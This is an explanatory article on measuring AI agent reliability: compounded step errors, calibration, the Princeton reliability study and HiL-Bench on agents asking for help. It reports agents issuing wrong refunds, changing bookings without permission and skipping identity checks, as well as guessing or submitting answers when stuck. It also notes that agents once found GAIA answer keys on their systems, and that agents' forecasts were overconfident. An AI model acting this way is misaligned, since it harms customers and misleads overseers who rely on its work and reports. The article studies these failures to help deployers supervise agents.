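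Dependence between errors matters much more when the risk is spread across many steps. Five steps that each succeed 92.4% of the time also give a product of 67%, but the true success rate could be anywhere from 62% to 92%. For 50 steps at 98% each, the product is 36%, and the true success rate could be anywhere from 0% to 98%. A deployer can therefore multiply the steps' success rates with little risk of a large error if only one step is weak, but has to measure how the errors are related if the workflow is a long chain of fairly good steps.

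### The exact rule, and how to measure it

There is a way to multiply that always gives the right chance of every step succeeding. Instead of each step's overall success rate, it uses the rate among runs in which all the earlier steps succeeded:

P(all steps succeed) = P(step 1 succeeds) × P(step 2 succeeds, given that step 1 did) × P(step 3 succeeds, given that steps 1 and 2 did) × …

In the example with a correlation of 0.3, the second step succeeds 73.2% of the time after a successful first step and only 10% of the time after a failed one. Its overall success rate of 70% is a weighted average of those two rates. Multiplying the first step's success rate of 0.95 by 0.732 gives the correct 69.5% chance that both steps succeed.

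The conditional rate is also the better guide to how well the agent can perform a step. A person who checks the first step and corrects any mistakes should expect the second step to succeed about 73% of the time, provided that corrected input is as good as input the agent got right itself. AgentEval's root-cause labels similarly separate a step's own failures from those caused by earlier steps.

Small correlations can have large effects in long runs. Let R be the chance that all the earlier steps succeeded, p the overall success rate of the next step, and ρ the correlation between that step's success and a clean record so far. Lin and colleagues show that the conditional rate is higher than p by

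ρ√(p(1 − p))√((1 − R)/R)

With p = 0.98 and ρ = 0.1, if every earlier step succeeded, the next step succeeds 98.3% of the time when R is 0.95 and 99.4% of the time when R has fallen to 0.5. In the second case, the chance of failure is 0.6%, less than a third of the 2% used in simple multiplication.

By contrast, Khanal and colleagues argue that correlated errors make success on long tasks rarer than multiplication predicts, because an agent that makes one mistake tends to make more. They also derive an upper limit on the success rate that falls as the correlation rises. The shared coin is a counterexample, since two steps that each fail half the time and always fail together give a run that succeeds 50% of the time, while the limit is 29%.

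They may still be right that an early mistake makes later ones more likely. Early mistakes lower the overall success rates of the later steps, so a deployer who measures those rates has already included the effect. If failures cluster in the same runs, more of the other runs are free of errors, and the true success rate for the whole decision is higher than the product of the steps' success rates.

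The steep declines that Khanal and colleagues found therefore need another explanation. One model, Qwen3 30B, completed 76% of short tasks. If a long task were equivalent to four short ones, the model would be expected to complete 33% of long tasks, but it completed 22%. The most likely reason is either that the parts of a long task are harder than a short task or that a long task has more than four times as many places to go wrong.

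### Measuring dependence in a simulated household

Lin and colleagues measured dependence in ALFWorld, a text-based simulation in which an agent does household tasks. ALFWorld includes a planner that can calculate how many actions remain from any position. They counted a step as correct if it did not make the remaining plan longer.

For an agent running on Qwen3.5-9B, multiplying the success rates of the first 20 steps gave a 49% chance that all 20 would be correct, but the actual figure was 62%. Over 50 steps, multiplication gave 14%, and the actual figure was 27%.

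Some of this clustering could arise because some games are harder than others. To control for difficulty, Lin and colleagues had the agent play each game several times and measured correlations within the same game. These were still positive, but their size depended on how strictly a step was judged. The correlation was 0.035 when a step only had to avoid lengthening the plan and 0.395 when it had to make progress. For a second model, Llama-3.1-8B, the correlation was 0.021 (compatible with no correlation) under the looser standard and 0.265 under the stricter one.

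Multiplying an agent's stated confidence across steps can also make a run look too safe. If an agent claims 95% confidence in each of four independent steps but gets each right only 85% of the time, multiplying gives the run an 81% chance of success, when the true figure is 52%. In a separate experiment with chains of four unrelated questions, Lin and colleagues found average calibration errors of 0.16 to 0.20 for single answers and 0.36 to 0.53 for whole chains. In the one condition where they detected a correlation between errors, accumulated overconfidence had about ten times the effect of the correlation. A deployer with an overconfident agent should correct its confidence in single steps before considering how the steps are related.

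### Recovery from errors

Even the exact rule gives only the chance that every step succeeds, which is lower than the chance that the run succeeds if the agent can repair mistakes. Agents often do this by retrying failed searches, noticing missing files and changing their plans. If the agent in the two-step example repaired a third of the runs in which something went wrong, its success rate would rise from 69.5% to about 80%, without any step succeeding more often on the first attempt.

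After the first wrong step in ALFWorld, both models got back to a position as close to the goal as before in about 60% of runs. Yet only 10% of Qwen3.5-9B's runs with an error ended in success, and 8% of Llama's. Lin and colleagues attribute this to the 50-step limit, which the agents used up while undoing the damage. That is plausible, but harder games probably cause both more errors and more failures, so the errors may not be the only reason these runs failed so often.

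Whether the agent can recover from a mistake also affects when a person should step in. A run in which the agent opens the wrong file might have the same chance of failure as one in which it emails the wrong customer. The agent can close the file and try again, so intervening there may add little. Intervening is more useful before the agent sends the email, because nobody can recall it afterward. Lin and colleagues therefore recommend comparing the expected result of intervening with that of letting the agent continue, instead of intervening whenever the risk of failure passes a fixed level.

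### Asking the agent during the run

Instead of combining step scores, an operator could ask the agent, as it works, how likely the whole run is to succeed. Lin and colleagues tested this with four models. Two had up to six steps to answer each of 300 questions from HotpotQA, which requires combining facts from several articles. The other two played ALFWorld games of up to 50 steps.

The researchers compared the agents' forecasts with a baseline that predicted success using only the number of steps taken so far. In the table, a positive gap means the average forecast was higher than the actual success rate.

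| Model and task | Runs that succeeded | Gap early in the run (points) | Gap late in the run (points) | Agent's forecast compared with step number |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B, HotpotQA | 66% | −10 | +29 | No clear difference |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, HotpotQA | 72% | +25 | +61 | Better ranking, worse calibration |
| Qwen3.5-9B, ALFWorld | 51% | −12 | +42 | Worse at both |
| Llama-3.1-8B, ALFWorld | 32% | +30 | +83 | Worse at both |

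The step number did well in ALFWorld because successful runs usually ended early, while failing runs continued to the step limit. The easiest task type took 16 steps on average and succeeded 97% of the time, and the hardest took 46 steps and succeeded 14% of the time. For Qwen3.5-9B, the step number had an AUROC of 0.76, compared with 0.53 for the agent's forecasts. Llama's forecasts had an AUROC of 0.29, worse than chance, so higher confidence tended to accompany failure. In a workflow like this, calling a person after a fixed number of steps would probably work better than waiting for the agent to report trouble.

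All four models were overconfident late in the run, when a warning would be most useful. There is less evidence about the strongest model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, which made only 13 late forecasts and did only the short task. The ALFWorld results come from small models, and a stronger model might do better over 50 steps.

A single calibration figure can hide this pattern. Suppose an agent always forecasts a 60% chance of success. That is too low early in a run, because 80% of runs succeed, and too high late in a run, because only 40% of the runs that last that long succeed. With equal numbers of early and late forecasts, the success rate across all forecasts is 60%, so the agent looks perfectly calibrated even though it is off by 20 percentage points at both stages.

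Lin and colleagues propose a metric that can be calculated for all stages together or for each one separately. The evaluator records the agent's forecast of success at several checkpoints in each run, and whether the run succeeded. It groups forecasts of similar size, finds the gap between the average forecast and the actual success rate in each group, and averages the gaps, giving larger groups more weight. Pooling all the checkpoints lets early and late errors cancel out, so Lin and colleagues advise also reporting the gap at each step number and whether the forecasts there were too high or too low.

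The pooled error can be low even when forecasts at individual steps are far off. On HotpotQA, Qwen2.5-32B's forecasts were 17 points too low at the first step and 32 points too high at the sixth. Adjusting the forecasts to match past outcomes across all steps together reduced the pooled error from 0.125 to 0.028, but left the overconfidence at late steps almost unchanged.

Operators need to check an agent's confidence in single steps separately from its forecast for the whole run, because one can be too low while the other is too high. Late in its ALFWorld runs, Qwen3.5-9B's confidence in its next action was 31 points too low, while its forecast for the run was 42 points too high.

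### What counts as a successful step

All these measurements depend on what the evaluator counts as success at a step. Evaluators usually count a step as successful if it achieved its immediate goal, such as finding the right order. Someone can normally check that as soon as the step is finished. But a step can achieve its goal and still ruin the run. For example, a refund agent might write a clear, polite message promising the customer a full refund before anyone has judged whether an exception is justified.

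The alternative is to count a step as successful only if the run can still succeed afterwards. This resolves the puzzle in the second coin example, where the first step succeeds on heads and the second on tails. That run can never succeed, so the first step never counts as a success and 50% is no longer the right confidence in it. Under this definition, a run succeeds exactly when all its steps do, and a mistake that the agent can still repair does not count as a failure.

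However, developers usually can't observe whether a run can still succeed. ALFWorld has a planner that can calculate a route to the goal from any position, but a refund workflow has none. A developer could restart the agent many times from the same point and count how often it succeeds. This works in a simulation, but not after a real payment has gone out.

The immediate definition is unreliable even with ALFWorld's planner. The published rates imply that nearly 70 of Qwen3.5-9B's 512 runs failed without any step being counted as wrong. An agent can fail this way by repeating harmless actions until its 50 steps run out.

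The two definitions suit different decisions. A shop deciding which step an employee should take over has to judge whether each step achieved its immediate goal, and to separate errors that began at that step from errors carried over from earlier ones. If the shop only wants to know whether it can trust the agent's forecasts for the whole refund, it can record the forecast at each step and later check whether the customer received the right refund, without judging the steps themselves.

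## The Princeton study: do agents fail consistently and predictably?

Scoring the steps of a finished run shows where that run went wrong, but the same agent might handle the same request correctly an hour later. A shop deciding which refunds to hand to an employee needs to know whether the agent keeps failing on the same cases and whether it gives any warning when it does. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues at Princeton University tested 15 models on both questions in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026). They concluded that reliability had improved only slightly over two years, despite large gains in accuracy.

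### Twelve measures of reliability

Rabanser and colleagues ran each model as an agent on two sets of tasks. GAIA (General AI Assistants) has 165 questions that call for web browsing, reading files or running code, and each question has one short correct answer. In τ-bench's airline customer-service tasks, the agent talks to a simulated customer and changes bookings or issues refunds under the airline's policy. It succeeds only if the database ends up in the right state. The study used 26 of the 50 airline tasks because the other 24 contained errors.

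The researchers repeated every task under identical conditions. They also reworded the requests with typos and abbreviations, made some tool calls fail, and changed details such as date formats. After each task, the agent rated its confidence from 0 to 100, and GPT-4o checked the record of the run for broken rules. The researchers calculated twelve metrics from these tests.

| Dimension | What the metrics measure |
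|---|---|
| Consistency | Whether repeated runs reach the same outcome, use the same kinds of action, take them in the same order, and cost about the same |
| Robustness | How much accuracy survives tool failures, changed data formats and reworded requests |
| Predictability | Calibration, discrimination, and the Brier score, which reflects both |
| Safety | The share of runs that break no rule, and how severe the violations are in the rest |

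The overall reliability score is the unweighted average of consistency, robustness and predictability, with predictability measured by the Brier score. Rabanser and colleagues report safety separately because an average could hide an agent that behaves well 99% of the time but does serious damage in the other 1%.

The 15 models came out between March 2024 and May 2026. They are GPT-4 Turbo, GPT-4o mini, o1, GPT-5.2 (at two reasoning settings) and GPT-5.5 from OpenAI; Gemini 2.5 Pro, 2.5 Flash, 3.1 Pro and 3.5 Flash from Google; and Claude 3 Haiku, 3.5 Haiku, Sonnet 4, Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.7 from Anthropic.

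### One success in k attempts, or k successes

Researchers summarise repeated runs with two measures. Pass@k is the chance that at least one of k attempts at a task succeeds, and pass^k is the chance that all k succeed. Suppose two refund agents each get 60% of requests right. Agent A always succeeds on six of ten types of request and always fails on the other four. Agent B has an independent 60% chance of success on each attempt, whatever the type.

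| | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| One attempt | 60% | 60% |
| pass@5 (at least one success) | 60% | 99% |
| pass^5 (five successes) | 60% | 8% |

The shop can make good use of agent A by sending four types of request to an employee and letting the agent handle the rest. It can't divide requests this way with agent B, which might fail on any type of request on any day.

Estimating pass^k takes more runs than it may seem, because the estimate depends heavily on luck when k is close to the number of runs. If an agent succeeds in c of n runs, the usual estimate is the number of ways to choose k successful runs divided by the number of ways to choose any k runs. *AgentWorld* (2026) gives the example of 8 successes in 10 runs, which yields an estimated pass^8 of 1/45, or 2.2%. One more success would have raised the estimate to 20%. An agent whose true success rate is 80% would succeed eight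 times in a row 17% of the time.

Rabanser and colleagues measure outcome consistency as (2p − 1)², where p is the share of successful runs on a task, and average the scores over tasks. A task scores 1 if every run succeeds or every run fails. With five runs, it scores 0.36 if one run differs from the other four and 0.04 if the split is three to two. The preprint used a faulty formula that gave 0 to any task with mixed results, so its published range of 30% to 75% for outcome consistency is too low.

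An agent that fails a task every time counts as perfectly consistent on it, so a weak agent can score well on consistency. Claude 3 Haiku got 12.9% of GAIA attempts right, but its outcome consistency was 0.84, tied for the highest of the 15 agents. Rabanser and colleagues observe that smaller models are often at least as consistent as larger ones and suggest that this is because larger models have more ways to solve a task. Part of the explanation may be that small models fail the hard tasks every time.

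### From GPT-5.2 to GPT-5.5

Princeton University's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker* publishes the current scores. Averaged over both benchmarks, accuracy ranges from 16.7% for the least accurate agent to 80.0% for the most accurate, while overall reliability ranges only from 0.69 to 0.87. Comparing OpenAI's GPT-5.2, released in December 2025, with GPT-5.5, released four months later, shows which parts of reliability improved. The figures for this comparison come from Princeton's GAIA and airline results for both models.

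| | GAIA, GPT-5.2 | GAIA, GPT-5.5 | Airline, GPT-5.2 | Airline, GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 33.2% | 62.8% | 60.3% | 79.5% |
| Overall reliability | 0.72 | 0.79 | 0.81 | 0.89 |
| Outcome consistency | 0.58 | 0.60 | 0.80 | 0.83 |
| Calibration (1 is perfect) | 0.81 | 0.88 | 0.73 | 0.89 |
| Discrimination (AUROC) | 0.80 | 0.76 | 0.57 | 0.72 |
| Robustness | 0.78 | 0.95 | 0.92 | 0.97 |

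On GAIA, accuracy almost doubled while outcome consistency barely changed. More than half of the rise in overall reliability came from one metric, accuracy when tools fail. GPT-5.2 kept only 62% of its normal accuracy on this test, while GPT-5.5 kept all of it. GPT-5.2's result is odd because the other 14 agents kept at least 95% and the test was mild. The published procedure makes 20% of tool calls fail but retries them automatically, so only about 2% of all calls return an error to the agent. Without GPT-5.2's low score, overall reliability on GAIA would have risen by about 0.03.

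How slow the progress in reliability looks depends on the scale used to measure it. The lowest overall reliability score of any agent is 0.69, so reliability had far less room to rise than accuracy did. Between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.5, the error rate on the airline tasks fell by 48%, and the gap to a perfect reliability score fell by 40%. On GAIA, the error rate fell by 44% and the gap by 25%. By this measure, reliability clearly lagged behind accuracy on GAIA, but only slightly on the airline tasks.

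The airline scores also show how the failures changed. The paper describes five runs per task, but the published figures for these two models are consistent only with three runs of each of the 26 tasks. From those figures, one can calculate how many tasks had mixed results and narrow the other counts to two possibilities.

| Airline tasks, out of 26 | GPT-5.2 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Succeeded in all three runs | 12 or 13 | 18 or 19 |
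| Mixed results | 6 | 5 |
| Failed in all three runs | 7 or 8 | 2 or 3 |

GPT-5.5 improved mainly by solving tasks that GPT-5.2 always failed. The number of tasks with mixed results stayed about the same, so those tasks now account for a larger share of the failures. They produced between 7 and 10 of GPT-5.5's 16 failed runs, compared with 7 to 10 of GPT-5.2's 31. A shop could have avoided most of GPT-5.2's failures by listing the kinds of request GPT-5.2 couldn't handle and assigning them to an employee in advance. That list would cover a smaller share of GPT-5.5's failures, although there would be about half as many failures.

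Across the study, agents also varied in how they reached an outcome, choosing similar kinds of action from run to run but taking them in different orders. GPT-5.5 scored 0.71 on GAIA for using the same mix of actions and 0.53 for using the same order. A rule that brings in a person after the third action would therefore interrupt the agent at a different point in the task from run to run. Tying the check to a particular action, such as issuing a payment, avoids that problem.

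### Calibrated confidence that doesn't help a reviewer

Rabanser and colleagues found that calibration had clearly improved in recent models, especially Anthropic's. Discrimination had generally improved on the airline tasks but stalled on GAIA, where some of the newest models were worse than older ones. The most accurate agent on GAIA answered 79.2% correctly, but its AUROC was 0.57, so its confidence was only slightly better than chance at separating right answers from wrong ones.

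Suppose two perfectly calibrated agents, C and D, each handle 100 refunds and get 80 right, and an employee has time to review 20. Agent C reports 80% confidence in every refund, so the employee has to pick 20 at random. Agent D reports 95% confidence in 80 refunds, 76 of which are right, and 20% confidence in the other 20, 4 of which are right.

| | Agent C | Agent D |
|---|---|---|
| Average confidence | 80% | 80% |
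| Refunds that are right | 80 | 80 |
| AUROC | 0.50 | 0.88 |
| Errors among the 20 refunds reviewed | 4 on average | 16 |
| Errors that reach customers | 16 on average | 4 |

The study's predictability score is 1 minus the average squared gap between confidence and outcome, counting success as 1 and failure as 0. Agent D scores 0.93 and agent C scores 0.84. The difference is small because an agent that is usually right loses little by always reporting the same high confidence. GPT-5.5 scored 0.84 on the airline tasks, and it would have scored the same if it had reported its average success rate of 79.5% every time. Its AUROC of 0.72 shows that its confidence carried some information about individual runs, so AUROC is the more useful figure for a deployer choosing cases to review. But 16 failed runs on seven or eight tasks are too few to measure it precisely.

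Repeated runs are another way to choose which tasks to defer. If GPT-5.5 had attempted each airline task three times and deferred whenever the outcomes differed, it would have deferred 5 of the 26 tasks. It would have been right on 86% to 90% of the tasks it kept, compared with 79.5% for single runs. This method takes three times as much computing and works only for steps that the agent can repeat harmlessly, such as calculating a refund before paying it. It also can't catch the two or three tasks that GPT-5.5 got wrong every time.

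### Wrong charges and refunds

For the airline tasks, the study used GPT-4o to check for violations such as changing a booking without permission, skipping identity checks, or giving in to a customer who wanted an exception the policy forbids. The most common violation across all models was a wrong amount of money, such as refunding more than the customer had paid. Rabanser and colleagues attribute this to the difficulty of precise numerical reasoning in transactions. But an agent may also get the amount wrong by applying the wrong fare rule and then doing the sum correctly, and the category doesn't separate the two mistakes. In a refund workflow, a calculator would fix the arithmetic errors, but someone would still need to check how the agent read the policy.

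Newer models broke fewer rules. In Princeton University's airline results, Claude 3 Haiku had at least one violation in 64% of runs, compared with 5% for GPT-5.2 and 6% for GPT-5.5. The last two figures are four and five runs out of 78, so they don't show that GPT-5.5 is worse than GPT-5.2.

Rabanser and colleagues describe most violations as low to moderate in severity, but their scoring makes violations look milder than the judge, GPT-4o, rated them. GPT-4o rated each violation from 0 to 10 and was told that 6 to 8 meant high severity, such as exposing personal data. The scoring then counts ratings above 5.5 and up to 8 as medium. A deployer should read the violations themselves before relying on the severity score.

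### Results for newer agents

The tracker does not yet cover models released since May 2026, but other researchers have run some of them repeatedly on harder work. *One Success Isn't Reliability* (2026) describes Thinkingbox, a benchmark of 507 business tasks, each run 20 times. GPT-5.2 succeeded every time on 44 tasks, failed every time on 77, and had mixed results on the other 386. Its success rate in single runs was 46.3%, but its estimated chance of 20 successes in a row was 11.8%. GPT-6 Astra's figures were 58.3% and 46.9%. Claude Opus 5's estimated chance of 20 successes in a row was slightly higher, at 47.5%.

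So GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5 are much more consistent than one would expect from the Princeton results, but not every model has improved. Kimi K3 solved 93.9% of the tasks at least once, the highest share of any model, but its estimated chance of 20 successes in a row was only 17.6%. For GPT-5.6 Sol, the corresponding figures were 86.8% and 22.0%.

Even among the newest models, the one with the highest success rate may not be the most consistent. *ExpertCrowd-SWE* (2026), a November benchmark of software engineering in unfamiliar code, ran each task five times. Claude Opus 5.5 earned full credit in 26.6% of runs and GPT-6 Astra in 23.4%. Opus 5.5 also solved more tasks at least once (47, against 36). But Astra solved 15 tasks in all five runs, compared with 9 for Opus 5.5. A programmer who can test several attempts and keep the best would do better with Opus 5.5, while someone who needs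 the first attempt to be right has a reason to prefer Astra on the tasks it handles.

Repeated runs can also show that a benchmark success was partly luck. In *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation* (2026), a Claude Sonnet agent passed 24 of 87 tasks at least once in five runs, but only 12 of them every time. On a set of 50 tasks, its results varied between runs on 46% of the tasks, compared with 18% for a GPT Sol agent under the same conditions. Some of the instability therefore comes from the agent rather than the task, and switching models may remove it.

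In hazardous environments, agents' inability to do a task may be a bigger problem than their inconsistency. *Exploring the Hidden Cost of the World Around AI Agents* (2026) compared ordinary tasks with versions that had hazards added to the agent's environment. The success rate of the five best models fell from 92.9% to 46.3%. For all 13 models that had four attempts at each task, more of the loss came from tasks they could no longer solve at all than from tasks they now solved only sometimes. GPT-5.6 Sol solved 93% of the ordinary tasks in a single attempt, but only 44% of the hazardous ones even with four attempts. These results cast doubt on the near-perfect robustness scores in the Princeton study, which by its own account tested only a small part of what can go wrong in practice.

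### How far the findings generalise

GAIA and the airline tasks cover little of what businesses ask agents to do. There are 26 airline tasks, so each one is worth nearly four percentage points. The study also tested each benchmark with only one set of supporting software around the model. Where possible, it set the temperature, which controls how random a model's word choices are, to zero. Rabanser and colleagues note that agents tuned for accuracy may need a higher setting, in which case the study could overstate how consistent they would be.

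Mistakes in a benchmark can look like unreliability in the agent. The faults Princeton University lists in the 24 discarded airline tasks include answer keys with the wrong passenger details, keys that require cancellations the policy forbids, and requests for flights on dates already past. On all 50 tasks, GPT-5.2 at its highest reasoning setting had an accuracy of 51.6% and a calibration score of 0.68. On the 26 sound tasks, its accuracy was 67.7% and its calibration score was 0.81. An agent that is confident and right looks overconfident if the answer key is wrong. A deployer who measures an agent against past employee decisions risks the same error, because some of those decisions will have been mistakes.

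In earlier tests on GAIA, agents could find the correct answers in a file on their own system or on websites that host the benchmark. The researchers have since removed the answers from the file and blocked common sites that host them.

The overall score gives equal weight to consistency, robustness and predictability, though their importance varies by job. A reviewer of the preprint on PREreview objects that the study gives practitioners no principled way to choose other weights. On the tracker, GPT-5.2 and another agent both have an overall reliability of 0.76. The other agent is more consistent (0.76 against 0.70) and more robust (0.93 against 0.85), but less predictable (0.59 against 0.74). A shop that plans to send low-confidence cases to an employee would probably prefer GPT-5.2, but couldn't tell this from the overall score. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026)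 builds on the Princeton metrics but keeps them separate, and recommends setting a minimum for each before testing begins.

A more basic limit is that the metrics describe whole runs. If a refund agent succeeds in three runs out of five, the score is the same whether it retrieves the wrong order in the other two or judges the exception differently. The metrics for actions don't show which step failed either, because they compare which actions the agent took without checking whether those actions were right. The study's metrics can show that an agent needs supervision, but the deployer still has to find out at which step. One way is to score every step in each repeated run and look for the step whose result changes.

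*DMAIC-Bench* (2026) partly addresses this by measuring consistency separately for three types of decision in analytical work, labelled go, divert and stop. GLM-5.3-Flash was unreliable on stop decisions and steadier on go decisions, while Claude Sonnet 5 showed the opposite pattern. On divert decisions, 11 of 13 agents failed every task at least once in three attempts. A single consistency score for each agent would have hidden these differences, and dividing work between a person and Claude Sonnet 5 based on GLM-5.3-Flash's results would have assigned the person to the wrong decisions.

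### Assisting a person or replacing one

Rabanser and colleagues argue that how reliable an agent needs to be depends on whether it assists a person (augmentation) or replaces one (automation). A programmer reviews a coding assistant's suggestion before using it, so an inconsistent suggestion is mostly an annoyance. When a customer-service agent issues refunds by itself, nobody catches its errors before they affect customers. An agent that succeeds on 90% of tasks and fails unpredictably on the rest might be useful as an assistant but unacceptable as a replacement.

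The distinction applies to steps as well as to whole agents. A refund agent could look up orders alone but draft its judgment of an exception for an employee to approve. The lower standard for assistance assumes that the reviewer would notice a mistake. If the reviewer can't, the agent is effectively making the decision. The assumption is reasonable for code with good tests, but in the Kosmos audits some weak interpretations became apparent only after a new analysis.

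Rabanser and colleagues recommend that agents used for automation meet minimum levels of consistency and safety before moving from a trial to real use, just as aviation requires certification before service. They don't propose specific values. In *New Paper*, an essay about the preprint, Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan suggest that an agent doing high-stakes work without supervision would have to be 99.9% to 99.999% accurate for unpredictable failures to stop mattering. They doubt that agents based on language models are on course to reach that accuracy.

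A 99.9% standard is too strict for most refunds. If an employee is right 97% of the time, then under the rule for deferring a step, the agent never has to be right more often than that, however much an error costs. Requiring 99.9% would leave the work with people who make thirty times as many mistakes as the standard allows. The standard makes more sense where the existing process is already that reliable, or where one fault could repeat across thousands of cases before anyone noticed. The study didn't test people, so it can't show whether employees would handle the same request more consistently than the agents did.

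An agent that consistently fails can also meet a minimum for consistency. If an airline required an outcome consistency of 0.75, Claude 3 Haiku would qualify with 0.76, although it completed only 20.5% of the airline runs correctly. A minimum for pass^k avoids this because pass^k counts only repeated success. The airline could use its own past cases to set a separate minimum for each type of request, and let the agent work alone only on the types where it meets that minimum.

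## HiL-Bench: do agents know when to ask for help?

A shop can decide in advance which types of refund request go to an employee, but it can't foresee every detail a particular request will leave out. If the agent finds such a gap, it can ask a person one question and carry on, which usually takes less of the person's time than handing over the case. That works only if the agent notices the gap and asks instead of guessing. Scale AI, which sells training data and evaluations to AI developers, released a test of this ability in April 2026. In *HIL-BENCH (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)*, Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues (2026) took 300 tasks that leading models could mostly solve and removed or muddled some of the information needed to solve them.

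### What a task looks like

Half of the tasks involve changing real software, and half involve writing a database query to answer a question. Each task contains three to five "blockers", gaps the agent can't fill by itself. Of the 1,131 blockers, 42% are missing information, 36% are ambiguous requests, and 22% are contradictions, such as a question about northern California schools that names schools in southern California.

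One database question concerns "quick pit stops". It seems complete until the agent searches the database and the accompanying business notes and finds no definition of "quick". If the agent assumed a limit of, say, 25 seconds, its query would run without an error and return a plausible number that would almost certainly be wrong. The agent could instead use a tool to ask a simulated person how short a stop must be to count as quick. It would then get the exact limit and could continue to the next blocker, since it has to resolve all of them to pass.

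The simulated person is a language model, Llama 3.3 70B, with a list of the blockers and their answers. If a question targets a blocker, the model returns the prepared answer. Otherwise it returns "irrelevant question". A question that covers several blockers gets at most one answer, and a vague request for more detail gets none.

Trinh and colleagues took precautions against lucky guesses. Reviewers rejected any blocker whose answer an experienced developer might guess, such as retrying three times after a failure. A task stayed in the benchmark only if reference models passed it at most 5% of the time without the question tool. At least one model also had to pass close to 90% of the time when given all the answers.

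Most blockers become visible only after work begins. In the database tasks, Claude Opus 4.6 found 11% of the blockers when it had the question tool but no database access, compared with 61% when it could explore the database. An agent that asks all its questions at the start would miss most of the blockers.

### Scoring the questions

Question precision is the share of an agent's questions that target a blocker. Blocker recall is the share of blockers that the agent resolves by asking. Ask-F1 is the harmonic mean of the two:

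Ask-F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Suppose a task has five blockers and an agent asks 50 questions. Four of the questions each resolve a different blocker. The agent's recall is 4/5, or 80%, and its precision is 4/50, or 8%. Its Ask-F1 is 2 × 0.08 × 0.80 / 0.88, or 14.5%, whereas the ordinary average of precision and recall would be 44%. If the agent had resolved the same four blockers with five questions, its Ask-F1 would be 80%.

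Ask-F1 gives precision and recall equal weight, regardless of how much time a question takes or how much harm an error does. A shop that loses $1,000 on a wrong refund would rather answer several needless questions than make that mistake, so it should look at recall and the number of questions separately.

### How much the models lost

Trinh and colleagues measured the share of tasks that each model solved at least once in three runs (pass@3).

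| Model and type of task | All information supplied | Had to ask | Recall | Precision | Ask-F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6, database | 90.7% | 39.3% | 61.2% | 54.3% | 57.5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, database | 88.7% | 35.3% | 59.2% | 35.6% | 44.5% |
| GPT-5.4, database | 86.0% | 17.3% | 22.7% | 54.3% | 32.1% |
| GPT-5.3-Codex, database | 86.0% | 5.3% | 14.0% | 55.3% | 22.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, coding | 69.1% | 9.4% | 34.6% | 26.3% | 29.9% |
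| Gemini 3.1 Pro, coding | 84.7% | 5.3% | 36.2% | 47.5% | 41.1% |
| GPT-5.4, coding | 67.3% | 1.3% | 27.0% | 52.3% | 35.6% |
| GPT-5.3-Codex, coding | 67.3% | 2.0% | 23.5% | 56.5% | 33.2% |

On the database tasks, Claude Opus 4.6 fell from 90.7% to 39.3% when it had to ask for help, and GPT-5.4 fell from 86.0% to 17.3%. None of the four models reached 10% on the coding tasks. Trinh and colleagues suggest that models fall back on standard guesses in coding because they know so many common patterns, and that they recognise gaps more easily in unfamiliar business data.

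Claude solved the most coding tasks but had the lowest Ask-F1 on them. It asked 4.7 questions per task, compared with 1.8 for GPT-5.4, and most of its questions were not about information missing from the task. Those questions lowered its Ask-F1 but didn't stop it from finishing the tasks.

### Three patterns of failure

Trinh and colleagues had another model, Claude Sonnet 4, classify more than 3,600 failures. The GPT models typically formed a wrong belief and confidently acted on it. In one task, the business notes stated that a column called "economic_resilience" didn't exist, yet GPT-5.4 used it in a query to stand for "stable economic conditions". The question tool made little difference to these models because they rarely detected that anything was missing.

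Claude Opus 4.6 was better at recognising that it was stuck, but often submitted an answer anyway. On database tasks with the question tool available, it did this in 8 of the 20 failures that involved pursuing the wrong goal or making something up. Gemini 3.1 Pro asked many loosely aimed questions about databases, averaging 6.6 per task. Without the question tool, its most common mistake in using software was never running the query it needed, but with the tool it usually ran a query and got the details wrong.

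These patterns call for different kinds of supervision. An overseer could catch some of Claude's failures by stopping any run in which the agent writes that the task is impossible. The same check would catch few of GPT-5.4's failures, because its records contain little sign of doubt.

### Training a model to ask

Trinh and colleagues also trained a smaller model, Qwen3 32B, to ask better questions. It earned 0.3 points for each question that targeted a new blocker and lost 0.1 for each irrelevant or repeated one. At the end of each run, it earned a bonus equal to the share of blockers it had found. They trained one version on 120 database tasks and another on 120 coding tasks, then tested both on 30 new tasks of each type.

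Precision, recall and the share of tasks solved all rose after training. Training on database tasks also improved the model's questions on coding tasks, and vice versa, so it had learned something more general than a list of typical database gaps. But with only 30 test tasks, a single task changes the share solved by more than three percentage points. The same kind of simulated person also answered questions in both training and testing, so the model may partly have learned which phrasings that simulated person accepts.

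The point values determine how readily the model learns to ask. Without the final bonus, a question is worth asking if it has more than a 25% chance of hitting a blocker, because a 25% chance of gaining 0.3 balances a 75% chance of losing 0.1. In a task with four blockers, the bonus lowers this break-even point to about 15%. A business whose experts are expensive to interrupt could raise the penalty for a wasted question.

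### How far fatal gaps exaggerate the loss

In HiL-Bench, one unresolved blocker is enough to fail the task, so missing a moderate share of them is very costly. Claude Opus 4.6 resolved 61.2% of blockers in the database tasks. If it had found each one independently, it would have found all four blockers in a typical task 14% of the time, and at least once in three runs 36% of the time. That is close to its actual 39.3%. (GPT-5.4 did much better than the same calculation predicts, probably because the blockers it resolved were concentrated in certain tasks.)

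If instead only one in three missed gaps spoiled the result, Claude would succeed in 57% of single runs, even though it would be no better at asking for help.

Pu, Lee and colleagues (2026) provide some evidence in *LHAW* on how often missing details make agents fail. They deleted details from existing tasks and ran agents on them repeatedly. They called a gap outcome-critical if every attempt failed, divergent if the results varied, and benign if the agent reliably worked out the missing detail. Of 215 altered office tasks, 68% had outcome-critical gaps, 25% divergent and 7% benign.

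So in about a third of these tasks, the agent succeeded at least once despite the gap. The share would probably be higher in ordinary work, because Pu and colleagues favoured details that a model had rated as important and hard to guess, and agents often failed these office tasks even with full instructions. In a separate set of 100 altered coding tasks, four models solved 69% to 79% without asking anything. But Pu and colleagues chose similar numbers of each kind of gap, so this isn't the rate in ordinary work either. A shop can measure its own rate by taking past requests, deleting a detail that customers often omit, and checking whether the refund changes.

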